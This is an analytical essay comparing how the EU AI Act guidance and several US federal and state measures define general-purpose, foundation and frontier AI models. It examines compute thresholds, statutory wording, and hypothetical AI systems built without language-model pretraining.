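The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out an "indicative criterion". A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

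The Commission chose training compute because it wanted a criterion that many companies, including small ones, could check easily, and because compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of its training data. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in future.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is based on the figure of one billion parameters in recital 98. To convert parameters into FLOP, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, with results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The conversion is rough. One of the eight has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Recital 98 suggests that this model is general-purpose, yet it falls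 below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same approximation, a model with exactly one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's spring 2025 consultation paper proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission explains the change in a footnote. Several models on its earlier list had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason to exempt academics, but it is unrelated to how general the models were. Even the higher threshold covers at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, according to an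 Epoch AI count cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the release of the guidelines.

The second half of the test requires a model to generate language, or to generate images or video from a written description. The Commission reasons that models can use language to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators because they can create a great variety of pictures, though it acknowledges that they usually have a narrower range of uses. Most general models today generate language, but a model that acts on the world without producing words or pictures fails this half of the test however many things it can do.

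The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion but "exceptionally" lacks generality or competence is not a general-purpose model, and a model that misses the criterion but exceptionally has both is one. The Commission gives these examples:

| Model in the example | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
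| Trained on text, but unable to perform a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribes speech, or reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Sharpens images, or fills in missing parts | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it can do only that |
| Generates music or sound effects | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No, if it can do only that |
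| Models the weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No, if it can do only that |

The Commission applies its own criterion somewhat loosely. A tool that sharpens photographs generates images, but not from text, so on a literal reading it should fail the criterion. The sound-effects example partly shows what competence means. That model can produce speech, but the speech does not stay coherent over a short conversation, so it does not make the model general-purpose.

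Every exception in the table removes a model from the Act. The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the criterion but is still covered, so a developer with an unusual design can rely only on the general wording.

### Where the life of a model begins

The guidelines' account of what counts as one model also depends on a particular way of building AI, which starts with a large pre-training run. Developers constantly produce new versions, compress them and merge their weights, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission therefore treats everything a provider does after "the start of the large pre-training run" as part of the same model's lifecycle, including changes after release. A footnote describes that run as the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities.

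This rule prevents a provider from splitting one development process into a series of small models that each have a low compute total. If a different company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

The starting point is harder to identify if there was no pre-training. A developer that trained an agent entirely by reinforcement learning could argue that its model never had a large pre-training run. The Commission could answer that the main training run was "foundational" in the footnote's sense. That is the more sensible reading, but the footnote also requires a large amount of data. Some of the Act's duties also fit such a developer badly. For example, a summary of training content makes much less sense for a model that generated its own experience in a simulator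 than for one trained on books and websites.

### What legal force the guidelines have

The guidelines do not bind providers. The Commission states in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case needs its own assessment. But it also says that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls the criterion a "rebuttable presumption", one that holds until somebody proves otherwise. The Commission will probably use it that way, although Article 3(63) contains no such presumption.

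The guidelines are non-binding, but they still constrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of this kind and can't depart from them in an individual case without good reasons. A provider whose model doesn't meet the criterion can therefore expect some protection from being fined without warning. That protection is limited because, under the guidelines, a model below the threshold may exceptionally qualify as general-purpose.

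### The second tier: systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard rises as models improve, which makes it difficult to measure. As a shortcut, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission can change.

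A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before pretraining starts. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model harmless, because it regards safeguards as a way of complying with the duties.

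Providers must count more kinds of compute toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold than toward the 10^23 one. For 10^23, they count the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, they count nearly all compute that adds to the model's capabilities before release, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

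In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model's compute total does not have to include the compute used to train the large one. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that it never releases, distil it into one that needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and sell a product that is nearly as capable but stays under the threshold.

For cases like this, the Act also lets the Commission place a model in the tier by designation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission's service desk adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

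Designation makes this tier much less dependent on architecture than a compute threshold alone would. However, only a general-purpose AI model can have systemic risk under the Act, so the Commission cannot designate anything that falls outside Article 3(63). A narrow model for designing viruses would stay out of the tier however dangerous it was. If it is unclear whether an unusual model is general-purpose, it is also unclear whether the second tier can apply to it. The Audio Home Recording Act had a similar structure, in which the meaning of the innermost term limited which devices the rest of the law could cover.

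### The Omnibus and the first months of enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing this definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and bans AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size. The consolidated text on Eduverse, dated July 27, 2026, keeps the original wording of Article 3(63) and (64). The guidelines also appear unchanged, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 FLOP as the threshold at the end of July.

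Under the Omnibus, the definition also affects who supervises an AI system. The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If the provider's model is not general-purpose, a national authority supervises the system instead.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects them to have already checked their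 models against the criteria for both tiers.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Both companies' language models fit the definition on any reading, so we can learn little from these first steps about how the Commission would treat a borderline case. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

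### Does the Act decide who is covered, or the guidance?

On one view, the Act is technology-neutral and only the Commission's guidance favours one method, so the law will adapt when the technology changes. On another view, the guidance determines who complies, however a court would interpret Article 3(63), because companies and officials work from the guidance.

The wording of the Act supports the first view. Article 3(63) does not require self-supervision, a data set, a minimum size or a particular output, and recital 97 mentions reinforcement learning. The Commission can withdraw or amend its guidelines without asking the legislature, and has promised to review them when technology or experience makes that necessary. The Act is not perfectly neutral, since Article 51 itself contains the 10^25 presumption. But that presumption does not depend on how a developer uses the compute, and the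 Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The second view has more support in how people talk about the rules. The announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* defines general-purpose models as those trained with over 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language. It leaves out the exceptions, as well as images and video. Companies have good reason to use the same shorthand, because a number is easier to check than generality. Enforcement began only four months ago, so a Court of Justice judgment on Article 3(63) is probably years away. Before the guidelines existed, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) had raised questions about whether the rules were enforceable and future-proof.

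The first view describes the law more accurately, but the second better predicts what companies will do. The guidelines mainly change who has to act first. A provider whose model meets the criterion has to explain why the Act should not apply. If a model does not meet it, the Commission has to find out that the model exists, establish that it is general and competent, and justify calling it exceptional. This makes no difference for the large companies that train language models, because they train them with far more than 10^23 FLOP. It would matter to a developer that the AI Office isn't watching and whose method the guidelines don't describe. The Commission could remove much of the doubt about such cases, without changing the Act, by adding to the guidelines an example of a general model that is covered although it had no self-supervised pretraining and generates no language.

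## US definitions of foundation models and frontier models

The EU's definition mentions self-supervision only as an example. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made it one of several conditions in 2023. Later American drafters mostly dropped that condition, but they kept other terms that come from language models and made them compulsory. California adopted a three-part definition of a foundation model in 2025. New York and Illinois have since followed it closely, and the FRONTIER Act would write it into federal law.

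### Executive Order 14110

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", where "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the definition in full. It covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used in many contexts, and it specified that such a model "generally uses self-supervision". The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was still covered if its developer added safeguards.

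The word "generally", which the order took from the Stanford report on foundation models, is hard to apply to a single model. It might mean that the developer used self-supervision for most of the training, or only that models of this kind are usually trained with it. On the first reading, a language model whose developer used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining might not qualify.

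Nobody had to resolve this, because the order's reporting duties depended on a second definition. The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for those duties and set interim conditions until then. The interim conditions covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by switching to a different number format. Models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23. In September 2024 the department proposed keeping the 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before there was a final rule.

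The part of the order that companies had to apply was therefore close to technology-neutral. Apart from the biological clause, it did not mention data, self-supervision or generality.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, took the same approach as the placeholder. It defined a "covered model" as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the final version added the $100 million cost condition. A separate clause covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Neither clause mentioned broad data or generality, so the bill would have covered a weather model that met the compute and cost thresholds.

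The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it a pared-down successor and lists what had gone, including compulsory shutdown capabilities, annual outside audits and penalties that rose with the cost of compute. The definition of the covered model also became narrower. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a foundation model has to meet three conditions:

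1. Its developer trained it on "a broad data set".
2. It is "designed for generality of output".
3. People can adapt it to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A weather model above that threshold would still be outside the law, because its developer designed it for one kind of output.

This wording almost certainly came from Europe. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, which defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The phrase "distinctive tasks" is odd enough that two drafters are unlikely to have come up with it separately. During negotiations, the EU replaced this definition with the one for general-purpose AI models. California later enacted a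 version of the abandoned definition with one small change, replacing "broad data at scale" with "a broad data set".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill about disclosing training data, also keeps the older American requirement that a foundation model "generally uses self-supervision". It adds California's "designed for generality of output" and lowers the size condition to "generally" at least a billion parameters. Two of its three sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, outlined a broader safety bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November.

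| Measure | Data | Training method | Generality | Size (parameters) | Compute (operations) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition | Broad data | Generally uses self-supervision | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | At least tens of billions | No condition | Strong at tasks that pose a serious risk, or easy to make so |
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder | No condition, but a lower threshold for biological data | No condition | No condition | No condition | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | No condition |
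| SB 1047, May 2024 | No condition | No condition | No condition | No condition | More than 10^26 | Alternative to compute: expected to perform like a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| SB 1047, final | No condition | No condition | No condition | No condition | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million | No condition |
| SB 53 | A broad data set | No condition | Designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many tasks | No condition | More than 10^26 | No condition |
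| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Broad data | Generally uses self-supervision | Designed for generality of output, and widely applicable or adaptable | Generally at least 1 billion | More than 10^26 is one of four ways to bring a provider under the bill | High performance at risky tasks is another |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A broad data set | No condition | Designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many tasks | No condition | More than 10^26 | No condition |

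The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are easier to satisfy than the main definition in the executive order, because they omit its conditions on self-supervision, size and dangerous capability, but harder to satisfy than the placeholder and the definition in SB 1047. Their extra conditions probably exclude no model that exists today, because the developers known to use more than 10^26 operations use them to train general models on very large collections of text and images. Any effect will come later, if a developer builds a frontier model differently.

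### How a court might read "data set" and "designed for"

No court appears to have interpreted the California definition yet. To win a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the state's attorney general would have to show that the model meets all three conditions.

SB 53 does not define "data set". In ordinary English the term means a collection of information, which clearly covers the text and images used to train a language model. The term fits reinforcement learning less easily, because a program that learns by playing a game produces its own experience as it plays, and its developer may never have collected anything beforehand. Engineers distinguish "offline" reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed data set, from the more usual "online" kind, in which it gathers experience as it learns. A developer could call an expert witness to explain this usage to the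 judge.

The state could reply that many reinforcement learning programs store their past experience and learn from it repeatedly, and that this store is a collection of data. The condition would still have meaning under that reading, because the collection would have to be broad. The state could also appeal to the law's purpose. SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and that danger does not obviously depend on where the training data came from.

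Other parts of the text support the developer's reading. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning only among the changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that its drafters were thinking of an existing model that had learned from collected data. The change from "broad data" to "a broad data set" also slightly supports the idea of a fixed collection. The developer's reading seems more natural, but a judge who thought it defeated the law's purpose could adopt the state's reading without departing very far from the wording.

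California's SB 53 also leaves "broad" undefined. A model trained on the DNA of thousands of species learns from many organisms but from only one kind of data. The executive order covered such models with a lower threshold for biological data, but SB 53 has no equivalent. SB 53 would cover such a model only if its data counted as broad, its output counted as general, and its training used more than 10^26 operations, which is far more than biological models have needed.

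American courts have more experience interpreting "designed for". In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a local rule on shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It held that "designed" refers to the manufacturer's design, regardless of the customer's intent, and covers at least any item used principally with illegal drugs because of its objective features. Judges interpreting an AI statute would not have to follow that case, but it is an obvious place to start.

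On this approach, a developer could not avoid SB 53 by calling its model a coding assistant. If the developer trained the model on text from across the web and let it produce text on any subject, those features would show that the model was designed for generality. A harder case would be a model that its developer intended for one task but that unexpectedly proved able to do many others, because it is awkward to say that anybody designed that generality. Such a case could arise in practice, since developers have often been surprised by their models' abilities.

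The phrase "generality of output" is also ambiguous: it could refer to the form of the output or to what the output can achieve. A language model is general in both senses. A model that controls machines might produce only motor commands, a narrow form of output, but use them to cook, weld and sort parcels. SB 53's definition of an AI model helps the state argue that such a model is covered, because it refers to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The drafters were evidently not thinking only of words and pictures.

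The adaptability condition should cause less trouble. A model is adaptable if somebody could adapt it, whether or not anyone has, and most models that meet the generality condition would meet this one too.

### What counts toward 10^26

Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. This rule is sensible now that developers use so much compute for reinforcement learning. It also means a model can become a frontier model after its original training run, when its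 developer improves it.

If a developer trained a model using only reinforcement learning, there would be no preceding foundation model. The compute would still count, because the reinforcement learning would be the original training run. The developer's best argument for staying outside the law would therefore be that the model was not trained on a broad data set.

SB 53 is less clear about how much of the computation in reinforcement learning counts. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. It then learns from some of them, which takes about six. If the model generates 100 attempts of equal length and learns from the best ten, generation takes 200 units of computation and learning takes 60. A developer that counted only the learning would report less than a quarter of the reinforcement learning total. At that ratio, if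 learning took 10^25 operations after pretraining that used 7 × 10^25, the total would be 8 × 10^25 without generation and about 1.13 × 10^26 with it. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both, since the model cannot learn from attempts it has not made. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly settle a similar point for synthetic data, but SB 53 does not.

The clause also does not mention failed runs, small experiments, or the compute used for a larger model that the developer distilled into a smaller one. Under the statute, the total "shall include" the listed items, so one could argue that other items count too. But a company that left out its failed experiments would have a good defence, because those experiments did not train the model in question.

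A different problem arises when two companies contribute to one model. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and lets anyone download it, and company B then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model looks like a frontier model. However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Company A used only nine-tenths of that amount, and company B used a fifth. On a literal reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, so neither company has any duties.

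The limit on who counts as a developer usefully excludes a start-up that makes small changes to another company's frontier model, but it works less well when the second company does a large share of the training. The compute test in the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would leave the same gap because it counts only computing "used by the entity". The bill could still cover that second company in other ways, for instance if it had more than ten million monthly users.

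The FRONTIER Act omits the words "or intends to use", which appear in the California text. It covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer halfway through a very large training run could argue that no such model exists yet. A court would probably reject the argument, because it would leave the word "initiated" with no effect, but the California wording avoids the dispute.

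The bill also replaces California's "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes use little or no training compute. The term also applies only to models that are already frontier models, so it cannot help determine whether a model has become one. The clause names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, so the flaw matters little as long as they account for nearly all later training. It could matter if developers invent a training stage that is neither.

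### How closely New York, Illinois and Congress followed California

The version of New York's RAISE Act that reached Governor Hochul in 2025 drew on SB 1047, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Amendments in March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found that their definitions of a frontier model "largely" align. Each definition starts with a foundation model and adds a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. The paper identifies differences in a revenue condition, the meaning of catastrophic risk and the list of reportable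 incidents. New York and Illinois therefore seem to have adopted California's approach to defining the model, probably with only minor departures. Small differences in wording can still decide a case, as the two versions of the frontier developer definition show, and judges in each state will work from their own statute.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, repeats California's three conditions almost word for word. Where California's text refers to "technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", the bill refers to the "technical specifications" in "subsection (l)", although it numbers its definitions instead of lettering them. The reference is probably left over from a lettered draft, since "frontier model" is the twelfth definition and l is the twelfth letter.

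The underlying definitions of AI also differ. California defines an AI model as a system that works toward "explicit or implicit objectives". The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal law, which refers to "human-defined objectives". A developer might argue that a system that sets its own goals falls outside the federal definition. This argument seems weak, because a person still chooses the training process, but California's wording does not give rise to it.

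Other federal drafters have left out the foundation model conditions. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" solely by whether it was trained using more than 10^26 operations. That definition would cover both an agent trained entirely in simulation and the enormous weather model. The drafters accepted some overinclusion and avoided the arguments about data sets and design.

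### The federal position at the end of 2026

A White House executive order of June 2026 set up what the Future of Privacy Forum describes as a voluntary framework for certain frontier developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The boundary of "frontier" matters less in a voluntary scheme because misjudging it does not break the law.

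The arrangement may have become firmer since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes a licensing bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If officials now expect to approve models before release, which companies they regard as frontier developers matters a good deal.

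In the House, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, which republishes official press releases. On the same day, Jacobs, Beyer and Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" without defining them and quotes Jacobs as saying the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2.

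Neither announcement is evidence of a move away from the California wording or of a decision to keep it, since a summary can easily omit the point. For example, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill explains "frontier model" and eight other terms but not "foundation model", on which the definition of a frontier model depends.

The threshold is also under discussion. In October, a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, as objecting that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The argument was about the number, and lowering it would not extend coverage to a model that falls outside the definition of a foundation model.

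### Why legislators share the wording

In explaining their legislation publicly, the drafters have mostly discussed uniform rules and said little about particular words. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and according to its summary, the bill would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained in a Q&A that the June draft would "federalize" the three state laws because their standards belong at the federal level.

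A shared definition would let a company that sells one model everywhere decide once whether the model is covered. Regulators in different states can also compare reports more easily if they cover the same models, and a legislature that copies a definition avoids repeating a debate that another has already settled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the rules were converging in their approach to governance but differed in what they covered.

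One reply is that courts could interpret the same words differently. Each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's statutes, so a California ruling on the meaning of "a broad data set" would not bind judges in New York or Illinois. Federal judges would interpret the FRONTIER Act independently and, under recent Supreme Court decisions, would not have to defer to the Commerce Department's view. The certainty the drafters want exists today mainly because every affected company trains models that easily fit the definition.

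Copying also spreads untested choices. California had little experience with its definition before others adopted it, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and New York amended its own Act less than three months later. If the states had chosen different definitions, they might have learned from comparing them.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws by arguing that required transparency suits a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". This is a good argument for the laws' duties, which let each developer write its own safety framework and revise it as models change. It does not apply to the laws' definitions, which are prescriptive rules about data and design. A developer whose model falls outside the definitions does not have to write a framework.

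How much this matters depends partly on whether a federal law would displace the state ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, so a state might have been unable to fill a gap in the federal definition. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". If the final law also leaves stronger state laws in place, a state could keep its own wider definition, but some of the uniformity that made the shared wording attractive would be lost.

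## Testing the definitions against AI built in other ways

The companies that frontier AI laws now bind all train large general models on huge collections of text and images, so none of them has had much reason to dispute a definition. A company that built a powerful AI differently might have a reason. Five test cases show which words would matter in such a dispute. Each is a plausible way to achieve general ability that differs from the current method. Researchers are working on all five, but by December 2026 none had produced a system as general and capable as the leading language models.

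### Five other ways to build a general AI

A simulation-trained agent learns only by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and its developer never assembles a collection of text or video. The agent starts with random parameters and tries out actions for reward. After billions of attempts across many worlds, it should have skills that carry over to new ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) covers small-scale work of this kind, in which agents practise in program-generated mazes and grid worlds. One of its methods, MAESTRO, stores the worlds where the agent falls furthest short of an achievable score so that the agent can practise in them again.

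The largest investment in this approach is in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver launched this year after leaving Google DeepMind. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

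A continual learner keeps adjusting its parameters while people use it, and gains most of its ability that way. Ordinary neural networks are bad at this because new learning overwrites old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, started a company called Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his OaK (Options and Knowledge) design, the agent sets itself subproblems, learns a skill for solving each one, and plans in large steps by combining the skills. But according to a Chinese news report, 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Sutton told a conference that nobody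 can build OaK yet and that artificial general intelligence may take five, ten or even twenty years.

The frugal learner is as capable as the best models of its day, but its developer trained it with only 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary progress would not produce one. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every nine months, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP models with 10^24 in about five years, but by then the largest companies would have used the same algorithms with far more compute. Building a frugal learner would require a method that the largest companies don't have, or one that gains little from extra compute.

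Developers could replace most of the training with search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that has no neural network and looks for the short piece of code that best explains a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at $0.000035 each. This result shows that a program can do some reasoning with almost no training compute, though the score is modest and the test is narrow. Case and Danger do not think the field should go back to purely symbolic methods.

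A team of specialists consists of many narrow models and some ordinary software that passes work between them. One model might write code, another read medical scans and a third plan deliveries. Eric Drexler imagined general AI as a collection of such services in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. So far, the coordinator has usually been a general language model. In HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, ChatGPT breaks a request into steps and calls specialist models to carry them out. A law that covers ChatGPT already covers such a system, so the test case assumes the coordinator is ordinary software.

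Like a language model, the video-trained robot model learns by self-supervision. It predicts hidden parts of video clips, which teaches it how objects behave. A shorter training stage on robot recordings then connects those predictions to motor commands. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) this way on more than a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and the model could then guide a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Many other robot models start from a language model and can still write text, which makes them easier to classify.

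### The results

The answers depend partly on compute, so suppose the developers of the simulation-trained agent and the robot model each used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The team's 40 specialists took 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, for the same total. The continual learner took 5 × 10^24 FLOP before release and uses another 10^24 every week afterwards. All five are on sale in Europe and America, so no research exemption applies. The simulation-trained agent and the robot model output actions, not words or pictures.

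| Test case | EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | EU guidelines' criterion | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | Executive Order 14110, main definition | Executive Order 14110, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-trained agent | Yes | No, but could be an exception | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes |
| Continual learner | Doubtful at release, yes later | Yes, if it generates language | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
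| Frugal learner | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on its size | No |
| Team of specialists | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
| Video-trained robot model | Yes | No, but could be an exception | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |

Article 3(63) does best because it depends on what a model can do. The executive order's placeholder covered "any model" above 10^26 operations. It applies easily to the two models that output actions because it has no condition about data or output. The order's main definition depends most on architecture and has no clear yes in any row. It would probably miss the simulation-trained agent, which learned neither from broad data nor by self-supervision. The robot model meets both conditions, but the order also required strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, and its examples were about weapons, hacking and deception rather than physical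 work.

The frugal learner's result under that definition depends on its parameter count. With 10^24 FLOP, its developer could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, or one with 5 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The order required "at least tens of billions" of parameters, so it might have covered the first model but not the second, even if they performed equally well.

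### Is a simulator a data set?

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only models trained on "a broad data set". The developer of the simulation-trained agent would say that a simulator is a program, not a collection of data. This is clearly true of the simplest simulators. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* includes a maze generator whose main instruction is a single command, and a short script that randomly chooses whether a river is lava, water or ice. A few lines of code like these can produce an unlimited number of worlds, each created only when the agent needs it.

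Both sides could cite how researchers use the word "data". Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) write in *Imagined Autocurricula* that training such agents usually takes "vast training data or access to accurate simulation", as if these were alternatives. A state attorney general could answer with *Agent-World* (2026), which describes simulated environments as "useful data sources", or with *SIMA 2* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's game-playing agent improves by collecting "experience data". The state's quotations are weaker evidence than they look, because a source of data is not yet a data set, and the agent produces the experience only as it learns.

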